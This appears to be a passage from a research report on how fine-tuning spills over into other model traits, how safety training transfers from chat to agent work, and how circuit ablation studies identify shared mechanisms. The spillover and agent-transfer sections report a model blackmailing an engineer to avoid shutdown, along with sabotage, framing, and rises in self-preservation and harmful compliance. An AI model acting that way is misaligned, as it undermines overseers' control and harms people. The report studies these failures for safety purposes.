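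One striking case doesn't show how often such effects occur or which traits they involve. Hunter and colleagues therefore measured them systematically, for 24 traits that include sycophancy, cooperation, power-seeking, spitefulness and care for the user. They raised one trait at a time by four methods:

- a system prompt that asks for the trait
- eight example answers in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers
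- reinforcement learning, with a judge model's score for the trait as the reward

The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Only Qwen3.5-9B went through all four methods, because the base version has no system prompt and the researchers didn't use example answers in the prompt with Nemotron. After each run, they tested the model on at least 100 questions per trait, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100. They had removed or rewritten questions whose answers also scored differently on several other traits, so that a change in one score would not automatically come with a change in another.

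### How Hunter and colleagues measured spillover

The researchers put each score *s* on the logit scale, as testers do with rates near 0 or 100%:

ℓ = ln[(*s* + 0.5) / (100.5 − *s*)]

The added half point keeps scores of 0 and 100 finite. They averaged ℓ over the questions for trait *B* and divided by *σ*(*B*), the standard deviation of these values over the original model and its altered versions. The spillover from trait *A* to trait *B* is then

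*S*(*A* → *B*) = [mean ℓ for *B* after raising *A* − mean ℓ for *B* before] / *σ*(*B*)

Suppose a model scores 50 on every question about power-seeking before it is trained for narcissism, and 80 on every one afterwards. The logit rises from 0 to 1.37. If the standard deviation is 2, the spillover is about 0.68.

The researchers made 240 attempts to raise a trait and excluded the 24 that failed to raise it by at least 0.2. They added 21 successful attempts to lower a trait. In the median run, the other traits changed by an average of 0.27 times the intended change, ignoring direction. Stronger training generally produced larger side effects, and the ratio of side effects to intended change was similar for every method.

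That quarter isn't all due to the trait in question. Because the average ignores direction, random variation adds to it instead of cancelling out. Hunter and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on three neutral datasets, built like the others but without a target trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, training on these shifted traits by about half as much as typical spillover. The study used only one run for each combination of trait, method and model, so individual cells in the matrix could change if the training were repeated.

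### Which side effects are predictable

The researchers compared several ways of predicting how supervised fine-tuning on one task changes the model's behaviour on others. The table shows the rank correlation between each prediction and the measured change.

| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| System prompt for the same trait on the same model | 0.58 |
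| Average effect of training the other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Best forecast by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| Training on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The models' forecasts of their own changes | 0.24 |
| Spillover in the opposite direction | 0.18 |

The best way to predict the side effects of training was to train another model on the same data and assume that its side effects would be similar. A developer could therefore try new training data on a small model first. Part of this similarity may come from the data rather than from anything the models have in common. Fifty answers that show cooperation also have a certain tone and express certain opinions, and all three models learned from the same answers.

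Using a system prompt takes even less compute, since it needs no training, and it predicted the side effects fairly well. But so did the average effect of training all the other traits, and this average is almost the same for a given column whichever trait is in the row. So a high correlation in this table doesn't by itself show that a method predicts the side effects specific to one trait. Subtracting the average effect before computing the correlation would be a stricter test.

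Asking the models themselves worked poorly, as self-reports also did for behaviour. The models correctly predicted whether a trait would rise, fall or stay the same 60% of the time, compared with 64% for one of Claude's best forecasts.

Spillover was often asymmetric. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism changed honesty and humility by only −0.08. After reinforcement learning, the effect in one direction predicted the reverse effect better than after supervised fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.56. This matters for safety research that looks for harmless traits to avoid training because they make a model more power-seeking. Using supervised fine-tuning to make a model power-seeking, then checking which harmless traits rise, would miss many of them.

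### Drift and harmful effects of harmless traits

Hunter and colleagues use "drift" to mean changes that occur whatever trait the training targets. In Qwen3.5-9B, supervised fine-tuning typically made the model more inclined to claim that it is sentient (by 0.72), more willing to comply with harmful requests (0.56) and less caring towards the user (−0.99). The pattern closely matched the difference between Qwen3.5-9B and its base version (correlation 0.88). Further training may therefore undo some of the character the developer created in post-training, even when the new data is unrelated to it.

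Several apparently harmless traits raised harmful ones in all three models. These are the average effects of supervised fine-tuning:

| Trait that training raised | Harmful trait that rose | Spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming sentience | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Taste for risk | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
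| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

The result for cooperation is easier to explain if the model learned to go along with whatever people ask. Drift probably also explains some of it, since training Qwen3.5-9B on other traits raised compliance by 0.56 on average. The cause makes little difference to someone who only wants to know whether a fine-tuned model is safe. The writing platform should repeat its tests of harmful behaviour after training the model on frank assessments, even though those assessments contain nothing dangerous.

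### What the spillover implies for the persona account

Under the persona selection account, training a trait should shift the model towards characters who have that trait, so the model should also gain their other traits. Some of the results fit this account. Correlations between traits in people predicted spillover in the model better than chance, and the correlation between the two rose from 0.32 to 0.41 for the trait pairs most strongly linked in people.

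Hunter and colleagues also did a factor analysis for each model, using its 73 to 89 altered versions as the cases. Unlike the leaderboard analyses, this shows which traits change together when somebody alters one model. The same three groups of traits appeared in all three models. The first combined narcissism, power-seeking, sycophancy and a taste for risk. In the second, care and agreeableness moved in the opposite direction to punitiveness and spite. The third combined honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. Self-preservation belonged to none of the groups, and it was also almost unrelated to the general alignment factor that Petrova and Burden found across models.

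Other results are hard to explain with this account. Cooperative people tend to be agreeable, yet cooperation training made the models less agreeable (−0.52) and less caring towards users (−0.52). If raising a trait selects a particular character, two ways of raising it should also have similar side effects. But the side effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning agreed at only 0.42, less than those of supervised fine-tuning agreed across different models.

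A defender of the persona account could answer that the two methods give different evidence about the character, since fifty polished examples suggest a different sort of assistant from answers the model found by trial and error. That may be right, but the defender then has to specify in advance which character each method will select. When the researchers told Claude Opus 5.5 to base its forecasts on the persona account, it did no better than when they let it choose its own approach. The account can help testers think of side effects to look for, but it doesn't replace measuring them.

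### From chat to agent tasks

Transfer from chat to work with tools matters for safety because developers long did most of their safety training in chat. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the training against harmful behaviour for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. That had been enough for models that people used mainly in chat. But in fictional dilemmas where a Claude 4 model acted as an agent, the training sometimes failed, and the model did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

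They considered whether other parts of the training had encouraged such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Better safety data reduced the misbehaviour, and later reinforcement learning didn't bring it back.

To close the gap, the researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios very like the test, in which the agent resists the temptation. They also tried training it on ordinary chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

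| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, agent resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, agent also reasons about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% or less |

Training on chats about other people's dilemmas worked as well as training on near-copies of the test, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on the chats also did best in a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies, hardly ever committed blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. If a model was trained on near-copies of a test, a low rate of misbehaviour on that test is weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

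The content of the answers seems to have mattered more than how closely the setting resembled the test. To produce the advice, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should act and why. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, almost the same as without any training. The questions were still about ethical dilemmas, so the topic alone can't have produced the improvement.

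When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to ordinary chat exercises, the model's behaviour as an agent improved faster, even though it never needed the tools. In one test, the model behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the persona account, since safety training might attach good conduct to a character called Claude and have less effect on other characters.

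These results come from one company's models on a few kinds of scenario, so they don't show that alignment training usually transfers. Seven months later, in December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads this work at the same company, so the remark carries some weight, but it is a general judgement and not a measured rate.

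Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a more favourable result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The two assessments are compatible if the test tasks are closer to the training tasks in one case than in the other. A second deception benchmark still tests deception, and the agents had worked on several benchmarks at once, so a trick that suited only one was less likely to succeed. Shaping a whole character, by contrast, means changing behaviour in situations that nobody has listed. A developer's report that a fix generalises is therefore more useful if it says which tasks the training covered and how different the new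 ones were.

### Why transfer doesn't prove a shared ability

Training on chess problems could make a model better at planning timetables for several reasons, so the improvement is not enough to conclude that the untrained model already used one planning ability for both. The training may have created something new, such as a habit of checking each step, which the model now applies to both tasks. It may have improved two separate abilities in the same way, for example by making the model write longer solutions. Or the model may only have learned to present its answers properly, without any change in its planning abilities.

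One way to look for abilities that existed before training is to give the untrained model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds 2% of the time on a single attempt has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If the trained model does much better on the first attempt but no better over 64, training has probably made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

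Cheng and colleagues found this pattern on AIME for a 7-billion-weight model they had trained on all six subjects. The untrained model caught up when given 64 attempts, but the trained 32-billion-weight model stayed ahead of its untrained counterpart throughout. On logic grids, training extended what both models could solve, which suggests that they had learned something new. But format is a problem here too, because a model that never writes its answer in the required form will fail all 64 attempts, even if it can solve the problem. The results also changed with the settings for randomness, so Cheng and colleagues advise caution in treating pass@*k* as the limit of a model's ability.

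Even if the untrained model could already do both tasks, it might have done them in separate ways. The direction of transfer also doesn't clearly show whether two tasks share an ability. Tasks that share an ability share it equally, but in the matrix from Yang and colleagues, logic training raised mathematics by 24 points, while mathematics training raised logic by only 9. The difference could come from how much room each score had to improve, from answer formats or from what else each task requires.

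A lack of transfer is just as hard to interpret. Two tasks may depend on the same ability, but if the model already has enough of it, training on one task might change only a final step that the other doesn't need. To find out what the model relied on before this training, researchers have to intervene in the original model, for instance by switching off the parts it uses for one task and measuring its performance on the other.

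## Disable parts of the network and see which tasks suffer

If a model uses one planning ability for both chess and timetables, damaging the parts it uses for chess should also make its timetables worse. Researchers can test this on open-weight models, whose internal activity they can read and change while the model runs. Neuropsychologists reason similarly about patients with brain injuries.

### Heads, blocks and neurons

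A language model splits its input into tokens and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. At every layer, attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block update these lists by adding their results to them, and all later parts can use the totals. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, for example from the subject of a sentence to the place where the verb will come. The MLP block, a simple kind of network, then processes each token's list separately. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which computes a single number. Google's small model Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads, 26 MLP blocks and more than 200,000 neurons.

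Ablation means switching off part of the network, usually by setting its output to zero. The part may never output zero in normal use, so this can cause more damage than just losing its information would. Some researchers therefore use the part's average output instead.

Activation patching replaces the output of one part of the network with the output that part had on another prompt. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" takes the verb "are", while "The key on the cabinet" takes "is". Researchers run the model on the singular prompt but give one attention head the output it had on the plural prompt. If the model now prefers "are", that head's output can affect the choice between singular and plural.

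Patching hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would take too long, so many studies estimate the effect from a gradient:

score = [*a*(*x*) − *a*(*x*′)] · ∂*m*/∂*a*

Here *a*(*x*) and *a*(*x*′) are the part's outputs on the two prompts, and *m* measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other. A part gets a high score only if its output differs between the prompts and the difference affects the answer. The highest-scoring parts make up the task's circuit. Because the scores are estimates, researchers then switch the circuit off to check that the task depends on it.

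### Single and double dissociation

Suppose researchers find one circuit for chess and another for timetables, then switch off each in turn. These are invented losses of accuracy, in percentage points:

| Circuit switched off | Loss in chess | Loss in timetables |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 40 | 3 |
| Timetables | 4 | 35 |

Switching off the chess circuit makes the model worse at chess but hardly affects its work with timetables. Neuropsychologists call this a single dissociation. It is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because chess may be the more fragile task. But switching off the timetable circuit makes the model worse with timetables and hardly affects its chess. Together the two results are a double dissociation, which a difference in fragility can't explain.

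If disabling either circuit had lowered scores on both tasks by about 35 points, the tasks would depend on some of the same parts. But those parts might not be involved in planning, since every task requires the model to read the question. To check, the researchers would also need to test a task that doesn't require planning, such as naming capital cities.

These experiments also need a random control, because removing any large set of parts can lower accuracy. If disabling random sets of the same size also lowers chess accuracy by 40 points, the chess circuit has no special role. Li, Khargonekar and Shen used such a control in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026). They used prompts made of long sequences of letters, where the number of Bs and Cs affected the model's answer, to choose eight attention heads in the small model Pythia-410M. They then gave the model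 sixteen short reports in English and asked whether more of them supported one state, such as an item being open, than another. Switching off the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

In practice, disabling the parts used for one task often harms another task more than the reverse. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) switched off groups of features in Gemma 2 2B. Features are patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable topics. Removing the groups for country facts left accuracy at 100% on verb tasks such as forming the past tense, but removing the groups for verbs lowered accuracy on country facts to 73%. Testing only the country groups would have made the tasks look separate. The comparison had no random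 control, so the verb groups may do more damage just because they contain more features.

### Early evidence that tasks reuse parts

Early circuit research studied single tasks, and critics objected that a separate circuit for every task would explain little about the model as a whole. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, the prompt mentions Matthew and Robert, then continues "Robert gave a ring to", and the model should supply "Matthew". In the second, the prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil.

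Together, the two circuits contained 32 different heads, 25 of which (78%) were in both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy the answer from the prompt. The main difference is that the repetition determines which name the copying heads avoid in the names task, and which object they look up in the colours task.

GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. Adjusting four heads to act as they do in the names task raised accuracy to 93.7%. This is better evidence of a common mechanism than the overlap alone, because the researchers used knowledge of one task to improve the model's performance on the other. But the comparison covers only two tasks, and both involve copying a word from the prompt, so it doesn't show how much unrelated tasks would have in common.

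### Which parts recur, and which are specific to a task

Li and Subramani (2026) made this comparison with six tasks and five models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. The tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, the task with two names, a multiple-choice question about colours, easy school science questions, and hard school science questions. The models were two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B.

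For each of 1,000 items per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of parts as that item's circuit, *C*ᵢ. The task's circuit, *S*, consists of the parts that appear in at least half of the item circuits. They measured consistency as the average share of an item's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

reuse = mean of |*S* ∩ *C*ᵢ| / |*C*ᵢ|

For specificity, they switched circuits off and measured accuracy on 200 new items:

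specificity gap = loss from the task's own circuit − mean loss from the other five circuits

Suppose a task's score drops 60 points when its own circuit is disabled, and an average of 59 points when another task's circuit is disabled instead. The difference is one point, so the circuit is hardly specific to that task.

They did all this for heads and blocks, then again for neurons, with two ways of scoring parts. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, while RelP uses different rules for tracing the answer back through the layers.

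| Parts | Scoring method | Median reuse | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Much the same heads and blocks recur across a task's items, but switching them off damages other tasks almost as much. This is less surprising given that more than 90% of the parts in Gemma's EAP-IG circuits are blocks. A circuit with a tenth of Gemma's parts has about 23 parts, and Gemma has only 26 blocks, so switching off such a circuit probably removes most of them. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were blocks.

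Addition was an exception. Disabling the heads and blocks that were in its circuit but not in another task's removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

The neurons that recur across a task's items make up a median of less than 1% of the model's neurons, but on most tasks switching them off lowers accuracy much more than removing a random set. Their small number may also help explain why their effect is specific to the task, because removing under 1% of the neurons leaves more of the network intact for other tasks than removing a tenth or more of the heads and blocks. Comparing neurons with heads and blocks therefore changes both the kind of part and the share of the network removed.

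### When two methods disagree about one task

Researchers often measure the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of parts both circuits share by the number of distinct parts across the two. Two circuits of 20 parts that share 14 have an index of 14/26, or 0.54.

Li and Subramani used two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to find circuits of heads and blocks for the same task, and the two methods' circuits had an overlap of only 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

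Much of an overlap of 0.56 between two tasks may come from the method's preference for certain parts of the network, such as blocks, rather than from a shared ability. To support a claim that two tasks share a mechanism, researchers need to name the method, compare the tasks' overlap with that of unrelated tasks under the same method, and test the claim with an intervention. The 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found is more convincing because they could repair the model's performance on one task using what they knew about the other.

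### Broader abilities in larger models

Li and Subramani only tested models with up to 4 billion weights. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each of these four domains with a different network in the human brain. For each task, the researchers chose the top 0.1% of neurons. Then, during each of the other tasks, they replaced those neurons' outputs with their outputs on a prompt that had a different answer.

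| Domain of the chosen neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 |

Disabling the neurons chosen for one task lowered scores by an average of 25.9 points on tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains, a double dissociation at the level of whole domains. The neurons chosen for different tasks overlapped by 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. Larger models can therefore have specific neuron circuits too.

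Part of the grouping may come from the format. Seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template with two worked examples, so some of their shared neurons may handle the template rather than physics. The researchers checked for the influence of vocabulary using GPT-2, which could represent the words but not solve the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

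The domains also differ in how much their tasks rely on the same neurons. Disabling a model's neurons for one social task lowered its accuracy on another by an average of only 7.9 points. A model's success at inferring emotions is therefore not strong evidence that it uses the same mechanism to judge social norms.

These groups don't necessarily contradict *CogBattery*'s finding that human categories such as working memory hardly helped to predict models' scores. *CogBattery* used different categories and compared models with one another, whereas this experiment looked at the tasks within each model.

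Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, separated the effect of the input from that of the task. They had five models calculate 2 × 1 + 3 or spell it out in words. The two tasks used different circuits, even though the expression was the same. Circuits for calculating with digits were similar to those for calculating with number words.

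They also tested whether one task's circuit was enough for another task, by leaving that circuit intact and replacing the outputs of everything else with those from a contrasting prompt. Arithmetic circuits mostly failed on grammar, and vice versa. Some circuits worked on another task despite overlapping little with that task's own circuit, probably because a few connections accounted for much of the performance. A low overlap therefore does not prove that two tasks are independent.

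### Heads whose output names the task

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a different kind of sharing by converting the outputs of heads into the words they most strongly favoured. On the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", one head in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct favoured "cities" and "towns", the kind of thing the task asked for, while other heads favoured the answer, "Tokyo". The researchers call heads whose favoured words describe the task lexical task heads.

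They looked for these heads in 17 simple tasks, such as finding capitals, antonyms or the maker of a product. Some prompts gave an instruction and others gave examples, such as "Korea: Seoul; Japan:". On average, 73% of a task's lexical heads were the same for both kinds of prompt.

To check that the heads do the same job in both cases, the researchers recorded the heads' average outputs under one kind of prompt and patched them into a prompt containing only "Japan:". Accuracy rose whether the outputs came from prompts with instructions or prompts with examples. Outputs from a related task, such as naming Japan's currency, didn't have the same effect. Patching recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task, so these heads explain nearly all of the performance on some tasks and only a small part of it on others.

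The heads also help explain why a model that can do a task fails under some wordings. Prompts that led to correct answers generally activated more of these heads, and more strongly. Strengthening the heads' output corrected some of the failures, which suggests that the model had the capability but the prompt didn't activate it. A prompt can also activate heads for the wrong task. After the examples "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea", the model gave "America" for the Bluesmobile, a car from a film, instead of its maker, Dodge. North Korea is both the maker and the country of the Hwasong-6 missile, and this prompt activated the heads for countries more strongly than an unambiguous prompt did.

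Yang and colleagues often had to multiply the patched outputs to get these effects, so the experiments show what the heads can do when amplified rather than how much they contribute in normal use. In a test with code, moderately strengthening the "Python" heads switched the model from JavaScript to Python 90% of the time, but strengthening them too much made it just repeat the word "Python".

### Two meanings of a shared part

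The 73% for lexical heads and the near-zero specificity of heads and blocks don't necessarily contradict each other, because Yang and colleagues varied the prompt for one task, while Li and Subramani compared different tasks. The lexical study also excluded blocks, which account for much of the overlap in the other study, and counted a head as shared even if its output named the task in only a tenth of each of the two kinds of prompt.

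Two tasks can use the same part of a network without using the same information from it. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the output of attention head 25 in layer 16 favours "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when it is to name a product's maker. Switching the head off could damage performance on both tasks, so by that test it isn't specific to either. But its output differs between the two tasks and stays much the same when one task is reworded.

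The word "task" causes a similar problem. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made variants of four tasks that kept the goal but changed the syntax, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested whether it was enough for another variant of the same task. Both circuits worked on each other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. Just one worked in 86 pairs, and neither worked in seven. Any drop larger than the estimated noise counted as a failure, so many failures may be small, but some were not. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for remembering what was in the first of several boxes reproduced 93% of the model's preference for the right answer, but only 27% when tested on the eighth box.

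Researchers who pool tasks before looking for a circuit can make the opposite mistake, finding a "shared" circuit that is mostly two circuits side by side. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and looked for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This circuit worked well on both tasks, although the circuits they had found for each task separately failed on the other. Of the connections in the combined circuit, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit and 55% were only in the boxes circuit.

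### Does overlap predict accuracy in a new format?

To help with prediction, circuits must show in advance where a model will succeed. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested 13 open-weight models on addition and subtraction problems written in digits or in English, Spanish or Italian words. They took the top 1% of neurons for each format and measured how much these overlapped with the top 1% for digits.

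| Format | Median accuracy | Mean overlap with digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 |

The models were more accurate on formats with more overlap. The amount of training data in each language could explain both the overlap and the accuracy, since all the models were probably trained on much more English than Italian.

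Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.75 for English, 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian figure wasn't statistically significant. With 13 models, the 95% interval for the English figure runs from about 0.34 to 0.92. These correlations compare models, so they don't show which sums a given model will get wrong.

The researchers measured how strongly each written-out sum engaged the model's neurons for digits. In English, the median correlation between this measure and a correct answer was 0.38. The model almost always failed when the neurons were hardly engaged, and succeeded more often, but still unpredictably, when they were strongly engaged. The measure therefore predicts failure better than success. Patching the neurons gave the same pattern, and random sets of neurons were much worse at predicting correctness.

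The model's uncertainty about its next token is a simpler measure, and it often predicted correctness better than the neurons did. In Llama 3.1 8B, it explained 11.9% of the variation in correctness for English and 20.4% for Spanish, compared with 11.0% and 5.3% for the neurons. Neither measure requires the correct answers. The neurons still added some information, but a tester with limited time should probably start with the uncertainty.

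Digits and number words are also much more alike than chess and timetables are. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) extends the comparison to code and word problems and finds a small core of neurons shared by all three forms of arithmetic, with lower-ranked neurons more specific to one form. This supports the idea of a common arithmetic circuit, but all three forms are still arithmetic. These experiments don't show that overlap predicts success on a task with a different goal, or how much training on one task will improve another.

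### Backup parts, short answers and propensities

Ablation can miss a part's role if other parts make up for its loss. When Li and Subramani switched off the neuron circuit for the task with two names, accuracy on that task didn't change. The scoring method may have picked the wrong neurons, or other parts may have supplied the same information. Patching can help distinguish these explanations because, as Li and colleagues point out, it can change an answer even when other parts compensate for ablation. If removing a part does no damage, that is therefore only weak evidence that the task doesn't use it. A random control doesn't solve this problem, because it only accounts for damage that any removal would cause.

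These methods also require access to the network, which buyers of closed models such as Claude don't have. Most of the experiments use answers of a few words and often score only the first token. A model that reasons for several pages may use different parts at different steps, and removing one could change the whole course of its reasoning.

Propensities in agent work are even harder to study this way, because the methods require pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different short answers. An agent's decision to attack an outsider's software may depend on dozens of earlier steps, and no single token marks it. The closest evidence in this report is the experiment that changed agreement and praise separately, but it used short conversations about simple facts.

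If the writing platform used an open-weight model, it could test a simplified form of flattery. It could ask the model to answer yes or no to whether weak short stories are ready to publish, with and without a sentence about how proud the writer is. It could then find the neurons that move the answer towards yes, and patch them while the model judges business plans and while it answers whether a text mentions a date. If the verdicts on business plans became franker and the answers about dates stayed the same, the same neurons would influence flattery in both kinds of work. The platform would still have to check full replies, because a model that gives a frank one-word verdict may still praise the work too much in a longer reply.
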